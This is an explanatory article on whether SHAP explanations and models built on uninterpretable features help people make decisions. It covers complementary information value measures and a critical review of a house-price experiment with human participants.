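# Can AI explanations help people when they rest on features people cannot interpret?

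## What are uninterpretable features, SHAP explanations and complementary models?

A predictive model is a computer program that turns a set of inputs, called features, into an estimate, such as the price of a house, the chance that a card payment is fraudulent or the probability of a disease. In many settings, a person makes the final decision and treats the estimate as advice. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain that advice, often with a list of features and the amount each one contributed to the prediction. The list is useful only to someone who understands those features, and often the person making the decision does not. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) concluded that models "are only as interpretable as their features", drawing on years of work with child-welfare screeners, course instructors, security analysts, clinicians and satellite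 operators.

### Features that people cannot interpret

An uninterpretable feature is a model input whose value a person may see, but they cannot work out what it means or how it relates to the outcome. This can happen for quite different reasons.

Some ordinary features are hard to interpret only because of how they are presented. A developer names a column "x12", or standardises a car's horsepower by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a familiar number becomes something like 0.4. Someone knows what the feature measures and could restore the label or undo the scaling.

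Other features are mathematical constructs that never had an everyday name. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes a widely used card-fraud dataset of 284,807 European transactions from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Apart from the time and the amount, each transaction consists of 28 numbers, V1 to V28, produced by principal component analysis, which replaces the original variables with weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. The publishers also withheld the original variable names for privacy, and according to *Credit card fraud detection* (2022) nobody can recover any meaning from the components. They are still good for prediction, and researchers still use them, most recently in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026). Publishing the names would only partly help, because people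 have no word for a weighted sum of many variables and no experience of one.

Models can also use patterns that human senses do not pick up. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye. It classified sex correctly in 86.5% of validation photographs from the same health study and in 78.6% of photographs from an eye hospital. Retina specialists cannot readily do this from the same images. In the hospital set, accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of the retina) and 69.4% for eyes with disease there, which hints at where some of the signal lies but does not identify it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the responsible features as elusive even after researchers have applied heat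 maps. These features never had labels, so restoring labels cannot make them interpretable.

People can also understand a feature's description without seeing how the feature relates to the outcome. One child-welfare expert who worked with Zytek and colleagues saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had significantly lowered a family's risk score, and could not imagine how that would protect a child. Zytek and colleagues therefore distinguish between features that are readable (in a known vocabulary), understandable (a real-world quantity people can reason about) and meaningful (plausibly related to the outcome).

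### How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used method for producing the list of contributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and a base value.

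Let *F* be the set of all *n* features, and let *v(S)* be the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. The SHAP value of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding a feature, over all the orders in which the features can be added.

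Suppose a model prices houses, in thousands of dollars, by the rule

$$\text{price} = 100 + 20a + 10b + 40ab$$

where *a* is 1 if the house has a garage and *b* is 1 if the owners have renovated it. A house with neither serves as the reference, at 100. A house with both gets a prediction of 170, and SHAP has to divide the extra 70.

| Order of adding features | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* |
|---|---|---|
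| Garage first, then renovation | 20 | 50 |
| Renovation first, then garage | 60 | 10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 40 | 30 |

The two values sum to 70. The product term adds 40 only when both features are present, so SHAP credits the 40 to whichever feature is added second, and averaging over the two orders splits it evenly between them.

Taking zero as the reference is a simplification, because Lundberg and Lee's base value is the model's average prediction. If half of all houses have a garage and half are renovated, independently of each other, the average prediction is 125, and the same house gets SHAP values of 25 and 20. The house with neither feature now gets −15 and −10. A SHAP value therefore depends on the reference as well as on the house.

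Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only method of explaining a prediction as a sum of feature credits that has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature, so software usually approximates the values for models with many features.

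SHAP values describe only the model, so they don't show three things a decision-maker might want to know: whether the prediction is right, what causes the outcome, and what a feature means. If the house above sells for 120, its SHAP values are still 40 and 30. Renovation may get credit only because owners renovate in expensive districts, and *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) gives examples in which the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to causality. If the garage is renamed "Feature X", its SHAP value is still +40, but the reader can no longer judge whether +40 is sensible.

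Some critics doubt that Shapley values are reliable even as a description of the model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases where a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero value while a relevant one gets zero. These cases prove that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in models that people use. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that fixing the mathematical problems adds complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. They also argue that Shapley values are in any case a poor match for what people want from an explanation.

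### Guess, see the AI, revise

To test whether any of this helps people make decisions, researchers often use a two-step study. Participants first look at a case and record their own guess. They then see the AI's prediction for that case, with or without an explanation, and may revise their guess. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this design for house prices.

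The researcher compares both of a participant's guesses with the actual sale price. If a house sold for $200,000 and the participant moves from $160,000 to $180,000, the absolute percentage error falls from 20% to 10%, an error reduction of 10 percentage points. Both guesses come from the same person and concern the same house, so differences in skill matter less than they would if the guesses came from different people. But a second look might improve a guess even without the AI, so it is more informative to compare groups who saw different models or different explanations.

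Recording the first guess also lets researchers see how people use advice. Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. The opposite failure is keeping a wrong guess when the advice is correct. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who follow the AI when it is right and their first guess was wrong, and who ignore it when it is wrong and their first guess was right.

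Explanations do not automatically bring people closer to that. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran studies with 1,626 people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Compared with a display of the AI's confidence, explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. People's accuracy often rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, and the net change was minimal.

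### Better than the person, or better than both

In a human-AI team, a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI's prediction. Suppose the person's average error is 20%, the AI's is 12% and the team's is 15%. The team's error is 5 points lower than the person's, but the person would have done better by copying the AI's answers. Complementary performance requires the team's error to be lower than both the person's and the AI's, so in this case below 12%. This standard is relative, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team can meet it and still perform poorly if the person and the model are both worse alone.

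In a regression task such as pricing, the team's answer may differ from both the person's guess and the AI's prediction. If the true price is 200, the person guesses 180 and the AI predicts 230, their average of 205 is closer than either, so averaging gives a more accurate answer than choosing one of the two.

EchoNext, a model that screens electrocardiograms for structural heart disease, is a real example of improvement without complementarity. TechTarget reports that the model was 77% accurate and cardiologists were 64% accurate on the same recordings. Cardiologists who saw the model's risk score reached 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. The researchers wrote that the model's lead over cardiologists who had its results "warrants further exploration" (quoted in AJMC, 2025).

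That pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls improvement over the person alone "human augmentation" and complementary performance "human-AI synergy". Across 106 experiments, it found no synergy on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, finds that teams perform 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the person and the AI. The second figure comes from far fewer comparisons (171, against 1,955 for the first), and results varied widely in both sets.

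### Why equally accurate models can differ in what they add

One obstacle to complementary performance is that the model may largely repeat what the person already knows. Imagine two models whose price estimates are typically off by 20, in thousands of dollars, and a person whose guesses are typically off by 20 as well. One model errs on the same houses and in the same direction as the person. Averaging its estimate with the person's leaves the error at 20. The other model's errors are unrelated to the person's, so they partly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 14. For two unbiased estimates with the same typical error σ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the typical error of the average is

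$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the person gains almost nothing (19 instead of 20). If two models are equally accurate, the more complementary one is the one whose predictions contain more useful information that the person's own guesses lack. Guo and colleagues formalize this as the complementary information value, which compares the best possible decisions with and without the model's predictions.

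People may have that information and still not benefit from it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that someone who knows exactly how a model's predictions relate to the truth can benefit from any prediction that is not redundant with their own judgement. Someone unsure of the model's quality can guarantee an improvement by using it cautiously, provided that the model has at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better model or a worse-informed person. On forecasting and social-science benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated.

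Uninterpretable features are one way to avoid this redundancy. A person who can interpret a house's floor area has already taken it into account, well or badly, so a model that uses floor area will partly repeat the person's guess. A feature the person cannot interpret affects that guess only through interpretable features that correlate with it. If the uninterpretable feature also predicts the outcome, most of what it contributes is new information.

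But the case for explanations rests largely on features that people can read. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments on classifying text and attributes most of the potential value of explanations to helping people use information in the features, which could add roughly 10% and 15% in accuracy beyond the AI's prediction alone. It is hard to see what a participant in Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment could learn from a row that gives "Feature Y" a value of 100 and an effect of −$6,200. Explanations therefore seem least able to help with features nobody can read, which are where a model can add most to a person's judgement.

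## How can we measure what a model adds to a person's judgement?

*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses decision theory to measure how much a model could add to what a person already knows. It is an earlier version of their house-price paper.

### What a signal is worth

The measure starts from a decision problem, which has a state, a decision and a payoff. The state is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether it will rain. The decision is what the person chooses, such as whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is a score for each combination of decision and state. In Guo and colleagues' example, taking an umbrella on a dry day scores −50, going without one on a wet day scores −100, and the other combinations score 0.

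A signal is anything the decision-maker can observe before deciding, such as a cloudy sky, the floor area of a house or a model's prediction. Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. After seeing a signal, this agent works out the probability of each state and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. The average payoff with signal *V* is

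$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[S(d,\omega)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where ω is the state, *d* the decision and *S* the payoff. The information value of *V* is *R(V)* − *R(∅)*, where *R(∅)* is the payoff from the best fixed decision without any signal.

Suppose that half of all days are cloudy, and that it rains on half of the cloudy days and a tenth of the clear ones. Without seeing the sky, the ideal decision-maker faces a 30% chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an average payoff of −30 and taking it has an average payoff of −35, so the ideal decision-maker leaves it, and *R(∅)* is −30. After seeing the sky, the ideal decision-maker takes the umbrella on cloudy days (an average payoff of −25) and leaves it on clear days (−10), for an overall average of −17.5. Seeing the sky raises the average payoff by 12.5, which is the sky's information value.

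### Decisions as a record of what people know

To find what a model adds, a researcher would ideally start from everything the person knows, but nobody can observe that. Guo and colleagues start from the person's decisions. They reason that if people use a piece of information, their decisions will vary with it. They therefore treat the decisions, *D*, as one more signal for the ideal decision-maker, and define the agent-complementary information value (ACIV) of a signal *V* as

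$$\text{ACIV}(V;D)=R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

If someone takes an umbrella exactly on cloudy days, the ACIV of the sky is 0 because their decisions already show whether it is cloudy. The ACIV is the full 12.5 for someone who decides by tossing a coin. A low ACIV can therefore mean that the signal is uninformative or that the person has already used it.

Someone who takes an umbrella only on clear days has an average cost of 47.5 a day, which is worse than never owning an umbrella. The ACIV of the sky is still 0, because an ideal decision-maker who knows the habit can infer the sky from the person's decision and do the opposite. *R(D)* measures the information in a person's decisions, and that information can be much better than the decisions themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses the same step and calls the result a calibrated human baseline.

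People's forecasts can be much less accurate than the best predictor built from those same forecasts. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, Byun and Wilder report a mean squared error of 0.514 for the forecasts and 0.154 for the predictor. A model could help such forecasters a lot by correcting their systematic mistakes and still have an ACIV of zero.

Decisions can also omit some of what a person knows. A radiologist who is 95% sure and one who is 60% sure may make the same decision, so a model that distinguishes the two cases will seem to add information that the radiologists already had. Guo and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the method cannot prove that a person used a particular signal, since something nobody recorded might carry the same information.

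### Two equally accurate models with different value

A small example shows how far ACIV can depart from accuracy. Suppose that house prices, in thousands of dollars, follow the rule

$$\text{price}=200+30A+30B$$

where *A* and *B* are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A person can read *A* and guesses 200 + 30*A*. Model P uses only *B* and predicts 200 + 30*B*. Model Q uses only *A* and predicts exactly what the person guesses.

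| *A* | *B* | Price | Person | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 260 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| +1 | −1 | 200 | 230 | 170 | 230 |
| −1 | +1 | 200 | 170 | 230 | 170 |
| −1 | −1 | 140 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

The person, P and Q are each wrong by 30 on every house, so each has a mean squared error of 900. Let the payoff be the negative of the squared error. With only the person's guess, the ideal decision-maker can do no better than the person, so *R(D)* is −900. Q's prediction repeats the guess, so *R(D ∪ Q)* is also −900 and Q's ACIV is 0. The person's guess and P's prediction together identify the row of the table, and therefore the exact price. *R(D ∪ P)* is 0, and P's ACIV is 900. (Simply averaging the two guesses would capture only half of that.)

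Suppose the person cannot interpret feature *B*. P still has the higher ACIV, because the ideal decision-maker needs to know only how P's predictions relate to prices, not what *B* means. A higher ACIV therefore does not show that a real person could get the same benefit.

### Estimating the value from data

Outside invented examples, nobody knows exactly how often each combination of signals and states occurs, so Guo and colleagues estimate a signal's value from past cases that record the signal, the person's decision and the true outcome. They train one predictor of the outcome on the person's decisions alone, and a second on the decisions plus the signal. They convert each predictor's output into the decision with the highest expected payoff. They then score both sets of decisions against the true outcomes and subtract the first score from the second.

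*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this kind of benchmark needs representative cases that the person and the model judged independently. If people had already seen the model's predictions, their decisions would contain some of the model's information, and the ACIV would be too low.

The estimate also depends on calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 40% of the days to which it gives a 40% chance of rain. With the payoffs above, taking an umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain exceeds one third. Suppose the predictor gives 40% on days when the true chance is 20%. The estimated "best" decision is then to take the umbrella, for an average loss of 40, when leaving it would have meant an average loss of 20. The signal looks less valuable than it is if the predictor that uses it makes this mistake, and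 more valuable than it is if the predictor trained on decisions alone does, because the baseline is then too low.

Guo and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the first kind of error is at most twice the calibration error of the predictor that uses the signal, multiplied by the range of possible payoffs. Their theorem does not limit overestimates, which arise from the other predictor. A well-calibrated predictor can still miss information in the signal. In the umbrella example, a predictor that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but uses no information from the sky.

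The choice of algorithm can change the estimate. On one chest X-ray task, Guo and colleagues estimated the same information value as 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting and 0.076 with a neural network. The highest estimate is more than 40% above the lowest. They take the results as support for choosing the best-calibrated algorithm, which was gradient boosting. But the neural network had the lowest estimate despite having the best payoff score. This is odd because each estimate should be the payoff score minus the same baseline, if the scores and baseline come from the same cases.

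### The value of one prediction

ACIV is an average over all cases, but a person pricing one house wants to know whether this particular prediction deserves attention. For that purpose, Guo and colleagues define an instance-level value (ILIV). Let *Z*<sub>v</sub> be 1 when the signal has the value *v* and 0 when it has any other value. Then

$$\text{ILIV}(v;D)=R(D\cup Z_v)-R(D)$$

The ideal decision-maker sees the person's decision and learns only whether the model predicted a particular value, such as 230. The result therefore describes how useful such predictions are in general, not whether the prediction is right for the house in question.

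The 2025 version of the paper also states that the ILIVs of all possible values add up to the ACIV, which is not true in general. Model P predicts either 230 or 170, so knowing whether it predicted 230 is enough to know its prediction. Each prediction therefore has an ILIV of 900, equal to P's ACIV, and the two add up to 1,800. The ILIVs would add up to the ACIV if each counted only the improvement in cases where its value occurs, which is 450 for each of P's predictions.

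ILIV-SHAP applies the SHAP formula to a prediction's ILIV instead of the prediction itself. Its values add up to the difference between the prediction's ILIV and the average ILIV, so they are in units of payoff rather than dollars or probabilities. Guo and colleagues show that the three properties Lundberg and Lee required of SHAP also hold for ILIV-SHAP.

The SHAP and ILIV-SHAP tables can give quite different information about the same case. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years, and compared it with laypeople's judgements. For one defendant, the model's prediction was 0.383 above the average. A count of three prior offences accounted for 0.186 of this, more than any other feature, but contributed only 0.00004 to the ILIV. The SHAP table therefore shows that the prior offences are the main reason for the high prediction, while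 the ILIV-SHAP table shows that they do almost nothing to make the prediction more useful to someone who has already formed a judgement.

The pattern also appeared across defendants. Younger defendants tended to get higher predictions, but age had no such association with the ILIV. One of the model's inputs was the score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Low COMPAS scores had little effect on the predictions, but some were associated with large ILIVs.

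A zero in an ILIV-SHAP table is easy to misread. It means only that the feature does not make this prediction more valuable than average. Everything that P adds comes from *B*, but *B* gets an ILIV-SHAP value of 0 because both of P's predictions have the same ILIV, which leaves no difference from the average to divide among the features. Participants in the house-price experiment did not have to interpret these values. They saw an ordinary SHAP table in dollars, with the features that supplied complementary information highlighted.

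### How the measure performs on existing data

Guo and colleagues applied ACIV to the task of detecting cardiac dysfunction, defined by two blood tests, from chest X-rays taken at a Boston teaching hospital. They trained five image models and tested them on 12,229 further images. The models had similar accuracy. Given one patient with the condition and one without, they gave the patient with the condition the higher score between 76% and 80% of the time. The total available information value was what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the radiologists' reports and all five models together. Each model provided information not used in the reports, and this information accounted for at least 20% of that total. The reports also added information to every model.

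The 20% figure probably overstates how much the radiologists did not know. Guo and colleagues used software to reduce each written report to one of three labels: positive, negative or uncertain. Reports of a mild and a severe abnormality can get the same label, so a model that separates them appears to add information that the reports already contained. The models also had an advantage because they learned directly from the blood-test results, whereas the radiologists were writing general reports.

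The X-ray analysis measures only potential improvement, because no radiologist saw the models' predictions. To compare potential with actual improvement, Guo and colleagues used data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. In that study, 1,088 participants made 34,783 predictions in four yes-or-no tasks, stating their confidence before and after they saw an AI's advice. The table gives the ACIV of the advice, the mean squared errors, and the gain, which is the fall in error.

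| Task | ACIV | Person's error | Team's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that ACIV predicts the improvement. The two tasks with the highest ACIV show the largest gains, but Census and Cities are in the wrong order. With only four tasks, a random ordering would match the gains at least this well one time in six. Ranking the tasks by people's initial error gives the same order as ranking them by ACIV, so we cannot tell from these data whether ACIV predicts gains better than initial error, a simple measure of how much room people had to improve. A stronger test would vary ACIV while keeping the task and people's skill the same. The house-price experiment does this by assigning participants to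 different models.

### A ceiling that depends on the payoff

ACIV is the most that a model's information could add if someone used it perfectly, and real people may gain much less. Guo and colleagues also analysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with a model's estimate. On a scale from no information to all the information available in the study, the model's predictions captured about 65% and people's first judgements about 15%. Once people had seen the predictions, their final judgements captured only about 30%, although they could have reached about 65% by copying the model.

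Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the potential from the loss. Their marginal value of AI information is the same quantity as ACIV, except that it starts from what the person knows and not from what the person decided. For squared error and a family of similar losses, they prove that

$$\text{actual gain}=\text{marginal value}-\text{cost of imperfect use}$$

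A person does worse with the model than without it if the average distance between their final decision and the ideal one, in the units of the loss, exceeds the marginal value. This comparison assumes that a person working alone makes the best use of their own knowledge, so it does not count the benefit of correcting systematic mistakes.

One source of this loss is correlation neglect, where people treat advice as independent of their own evidence although the two overlap. Suppose someone averages ten equally reliable, independent clues, each with a mean squared error of 1,000, which gives an error of 100. A model averages five such clues, four of which the person already has. An ideal decision-maker would count each of the eleven different clues once, for an error of about 91. A person who treats the model as an independent source counts four clues twice, for an error of about 102. The model's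 new clue could have reduced the person's error by about 9, but double counting added about 11 to the ideal error, so the person did slightly worse with the model than without it.

Amin and colleagues define overlap as the fraction of the model's clues that the person shares, which is 80% here. When overlap is low, even people who neglect correlation benefit from the model. At intermediate levels, a weak model harms them and only a strong one helps. At high levels, it is always better to let either the person or the model decide alone. In their framework, overlap stays roughly the same when a model improves by gathering more of the same kind of information, but a new sensor or type of data can change it.

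A model can also be worth more as an addition to a person's judgement than on its own. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A patient flagged by either one has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment, so each may be nearly worthless alone. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%.

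All these values depend on the payoff. If the loss from getting wet were 40 instead of 100 in the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home would be best even on cloudy days, and the sky would have no information value. In medicine, doctors may reasonably disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm, so two models may rank differently by ACIV for different doctors.

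A Blackwell ordering ranks signals without requiring us to choose a single payoff. One signal is Blackwell more informative than another if the ideal decision-maker does at least as well with it under every possible payoff. For a yes-or-no outcome, we only need to check payoffs that differ in the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. Guo and colleagues checked these thresholds in steps of 0.01 for the X-ray models. VisionTransformer had the highest complementary value at every threshold and Inception v3 the lowest, though the differences between models were slight. Some signals cannot be ranked this way, because each is better under different payoffs.

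### Other conditions for complementary performance

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider forecasters who give calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. They prove that any fixed rule for combining the forecasts will sometimes be less accurate than the worst forecaster, unless the rule always follows the same forecaster except when another is completely certain.

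An invented example shows why calibration is not enough. A person and a model each give either a 60% or a 70% chance of some event, and all four combinations are equally common. The event always happens when their forecasts differ, 40% of the time when both give 70%, and 20% of the time when both give 60%. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but when both give a 70% chance, the event usually does not happen. Only records of both forecasts together with the outcomes would reveal this, and an ACIV estimate needs the same records. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either such data or independence between the forecasters, which nobody can assume for a person and an AI.

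Without those records, a person can still fall back on the cautious use of the model that Byun and Wilder propose, for which they give an exact condition. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the model's signal and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the person's errors and the model's. In their basic setting, where errors follow a normal distribution, a rule that guarantees an improvement by giving the model some positive weight exists exactly when

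$$\gamma<\delta\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{total variance of the person's signal}}$$

The fraction on the right shrinks as the person becomes more accurate. Byun and Wilder tried to make the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini less correlated with people's errors by changing the models' instructions, for instance by asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of twelve combinations of instructions and tasks produced negatively correlated errors, and there the cautious rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00490. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes language models with complementary information as the training objective, so that they describe signals in a text that people's decisions have not used.

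*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) instead looks at cases where the person and the AI disagree. If the final answer to a yes-or-no question always matches theirs when they agree, the team is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when siding with the person against the AI is right more often than wrong. The same test, applied to siding with the AI against the person, determines whether the team is more accurate than the person alone. These conditions follow almost directly from counting correct answers, so they show where a team gains or loses accuracy but not why.

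The counts can still help show where a team goes wrong. In one of seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. They correctly kept their own answer in 202 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrongly kept it in 238 cases where the AI was right. Their accuracy was 76% alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 80%. Complementary performance occurred in only three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their departures from its advice introduced more errors than they prevented. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But a strong AI is also harder to beat because it leaves fewer errors to correct, and these datasets cannot separate the two explanations. Testing Campagner and colleagues'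 conditions also requires people's final decisions after seeing the AI's advice, whereas a researcher can estimate ACIV before anyone has used the model.

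## What happened when people were given a model that used features they could not read?

In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to price twelve houses each, first alone and then with an AI. The main result was that people's guesses improved about as much with a model that used two features they could not read as with a model that ignored those features. The model that used the unreadable features helped more only among people who saw a highlighted explanation, and the evidence for that difference has several weaknesses.

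### The houses, the models and the displays

Guo and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 421 remained after exclusions that the researchers had registered in advance. The houses came from a public dataset of 2,930 sales in Ames, Iowa, between 2006 and 2010. For each house, participants saw the year it was built, the number of fireplaces, how many cars fit in the garage, the living area above ground, and two numbers called "Feature X" and "Feature Y". They gave their guess on a slider that ran from $13,000 to $755,000.

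Features X and Y were the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials. Guo and colleagues removed the names and rescaled the values, so participants could see the numbers but not what they meant. In the published screenshots, Feature X is 360 for a house built in 2007 and 1,500 for two houses built in 1940 and 1941. These values suggest a rule of 300 plus 20 for every year between remodelling and 2010. The Ames data use the construction year for houses never remodelled and list no remodelling date before 1950, so the dates would be 2007 for the newer house and 1950 for the older two. If this is the rule, a higher value means an older renovation, and a participant who assumed that higher was better would have misread the feature. The values of Feature Y, from 100 to 160 in steps of 20, look like quality ratings of 5 to 8 out of 10, multiplied by 20.

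The six-feature model used all of this information, while the four-feature model used only the features that participants could read. Two extra useful features would normally make a model more accurate, and people might do better with it for that reason alone. Guo and colleagues therefore used random noise to bring the models to nearly the same accuracy, with average errors of 14.30% for the six-feature model and 14.51% for the four-feature model. The models differed much more in complementary information value (ACIV), which measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the predictions beyond people's own guesses. It was 4.61% for the six-feature model and 2.00% for the four-feature model.

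Each participant saw one of the two models in one of three displays, which makes six groups. All the displays showed the features, the AI's prediction and the participant's earlier guess. The first gave no explanation. The second added a SHAP value in dollars for each feature, as in this screen from the six-feature model:

| Feature | Value | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Year built | 2007 | +$7,700 |
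| Fireplaces | 1 | −$7,200 |
| Garage capacity | 3 cars | +$17,600 |
| Living area above ground | 1,542 sq ft | −$100 |
| Feature X | 360 | +$7,000 |
| Feature Y | 160 | +$31,700 |

The model's prediction for this house was $286,100. The SHAP values add up to $56,700, of which $38,700 comes from the two features that the participant could not interpret. Features X and Y still appeared in the four-feature model's tables, each with an effect of $0. Participants who saw these tables could tell that the AI did not use those two features, but they could not tell whether it should have used them.

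In the third display, the highlighted explanation, participants were told that the model got a "significant amount of human-complementary information" from the marked features.

Participants' pay depended on their squared error, but the published results use absolute percentage error. The two measures can rank the same guesses differently. Suppose two people each price two $200,000 houses. One is wrong by $20,000 on both, and the other is exactly right on the first and wrong by $30,000 on the second. The second person has the lower average percentage error (7.5% against 10%) but the higher squared error, and would earn less. The reported measure therefore only partly captures participants' incentive to avoid large mistakes. This applies to every group, so it should not favour either model.

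### What happened to people's errors

The table gives the average error reduction in each group, in percentage points. The last row is the six-feature figure minus the four-feature figure.

| | No explanation | SHAP | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |
| Difference | −0.37 | −0.34 | +1.63 |

Every group's guesses became more accurate, with error falling by 5 to 7 points. No group made a second guess without an AI, so some of the improvement could come from looking at the house again, but that seems unlikely to account for most of it.

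Adding a plain SHAP table made almost no difference to the error reduction, which was 0.08 points smaller with the table for the six-feature model and 0.11 points smaller for the four-feature model. People who saw that Feature Y had added $31,700 to a prediction did not use the prediction any better, on average, than people who saw only the prediction.

The six-feature model's advantage was also small. Across all three displays, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature model. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple comparisons) and came entirely from the highlighted groups. In the other two displays, people improved slightly more with the four-feature model, although its ACIV was less than half that of the six-feature model.

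Compared with people who saw plain SHAP, people who saw highlights improved by 1.06 points more with the six-feature model but 0.91 points less with the four-feature model. In the abstract published with the final paper, Guo and colleagues claim that highlighted explanations lead to "reliably greater reductions in error" than plain SHAP, without saying that this applies to only one of the two models. With both models weighted equally, the average advantage of highlighting is 0.08 points, which is practically nothing.

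### New information or corrected mistakes?

The four-feature groups improved by more than their model's ACIV seems to account for. If ACIV and error reduction are in the same units, the four-feature model's predictions contained at most 2.00 points of information that people's guesses lacked, yet error fell by 5.31 to 6.33 points. ACIV does not count the correction of systematic mistakes, which would have to account for at least 4.33 of the 6.33 points in the group without explanations.

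Such a mistake is easy to imagine here, because the houses sold between 2006 and 2010, and someone thinking of current prices might guess too high on nearly all of them. People could see this from any reasonable model's predictions, whether or not it used Features X and Y. That would help explain why the two models gave similar results, since either could provide most of what people needed from an AI.

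By the same calculation, people seem to have missed much of the improvement that the six-feature model made possible. The participants all came from the same pool, so an ideal decision-maker could presumably have removed the same 4.33 points of systematic error in every group. Adding the six-feature model's ACIV brings the possible improvement to at least 8.94 points, while the best group improved by 6.94.

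### Did people do better than the AI?

To achieve complementary performance, a group would need a final error below the model's 14.3%. Guo and colleagues report how much errors fell but not the final errors. They also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, by how far people's final guesses were from the AI's prediction. The average distance was 30.3% in the highlighted six-feature group.

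This is enough to calculate a minimum for the final error. If a guess is $60,000 from the AI's prediction, and the prediction is $20,000 from the sale price, the guess must be at least $40,000 from the sale price. The same holds for averages:

$$\text{final error}\ \geq\ 30.3\%-14.3\%=16.0\%$$

The calculation assumes that the distances are relative to the sale price and that the model was about as accurate on these houses as on others. The true figure is probably well above 16%, because 16% is the minimum and would be correct only if the sale price lay between the AI's prediction and the person's guess for every house.

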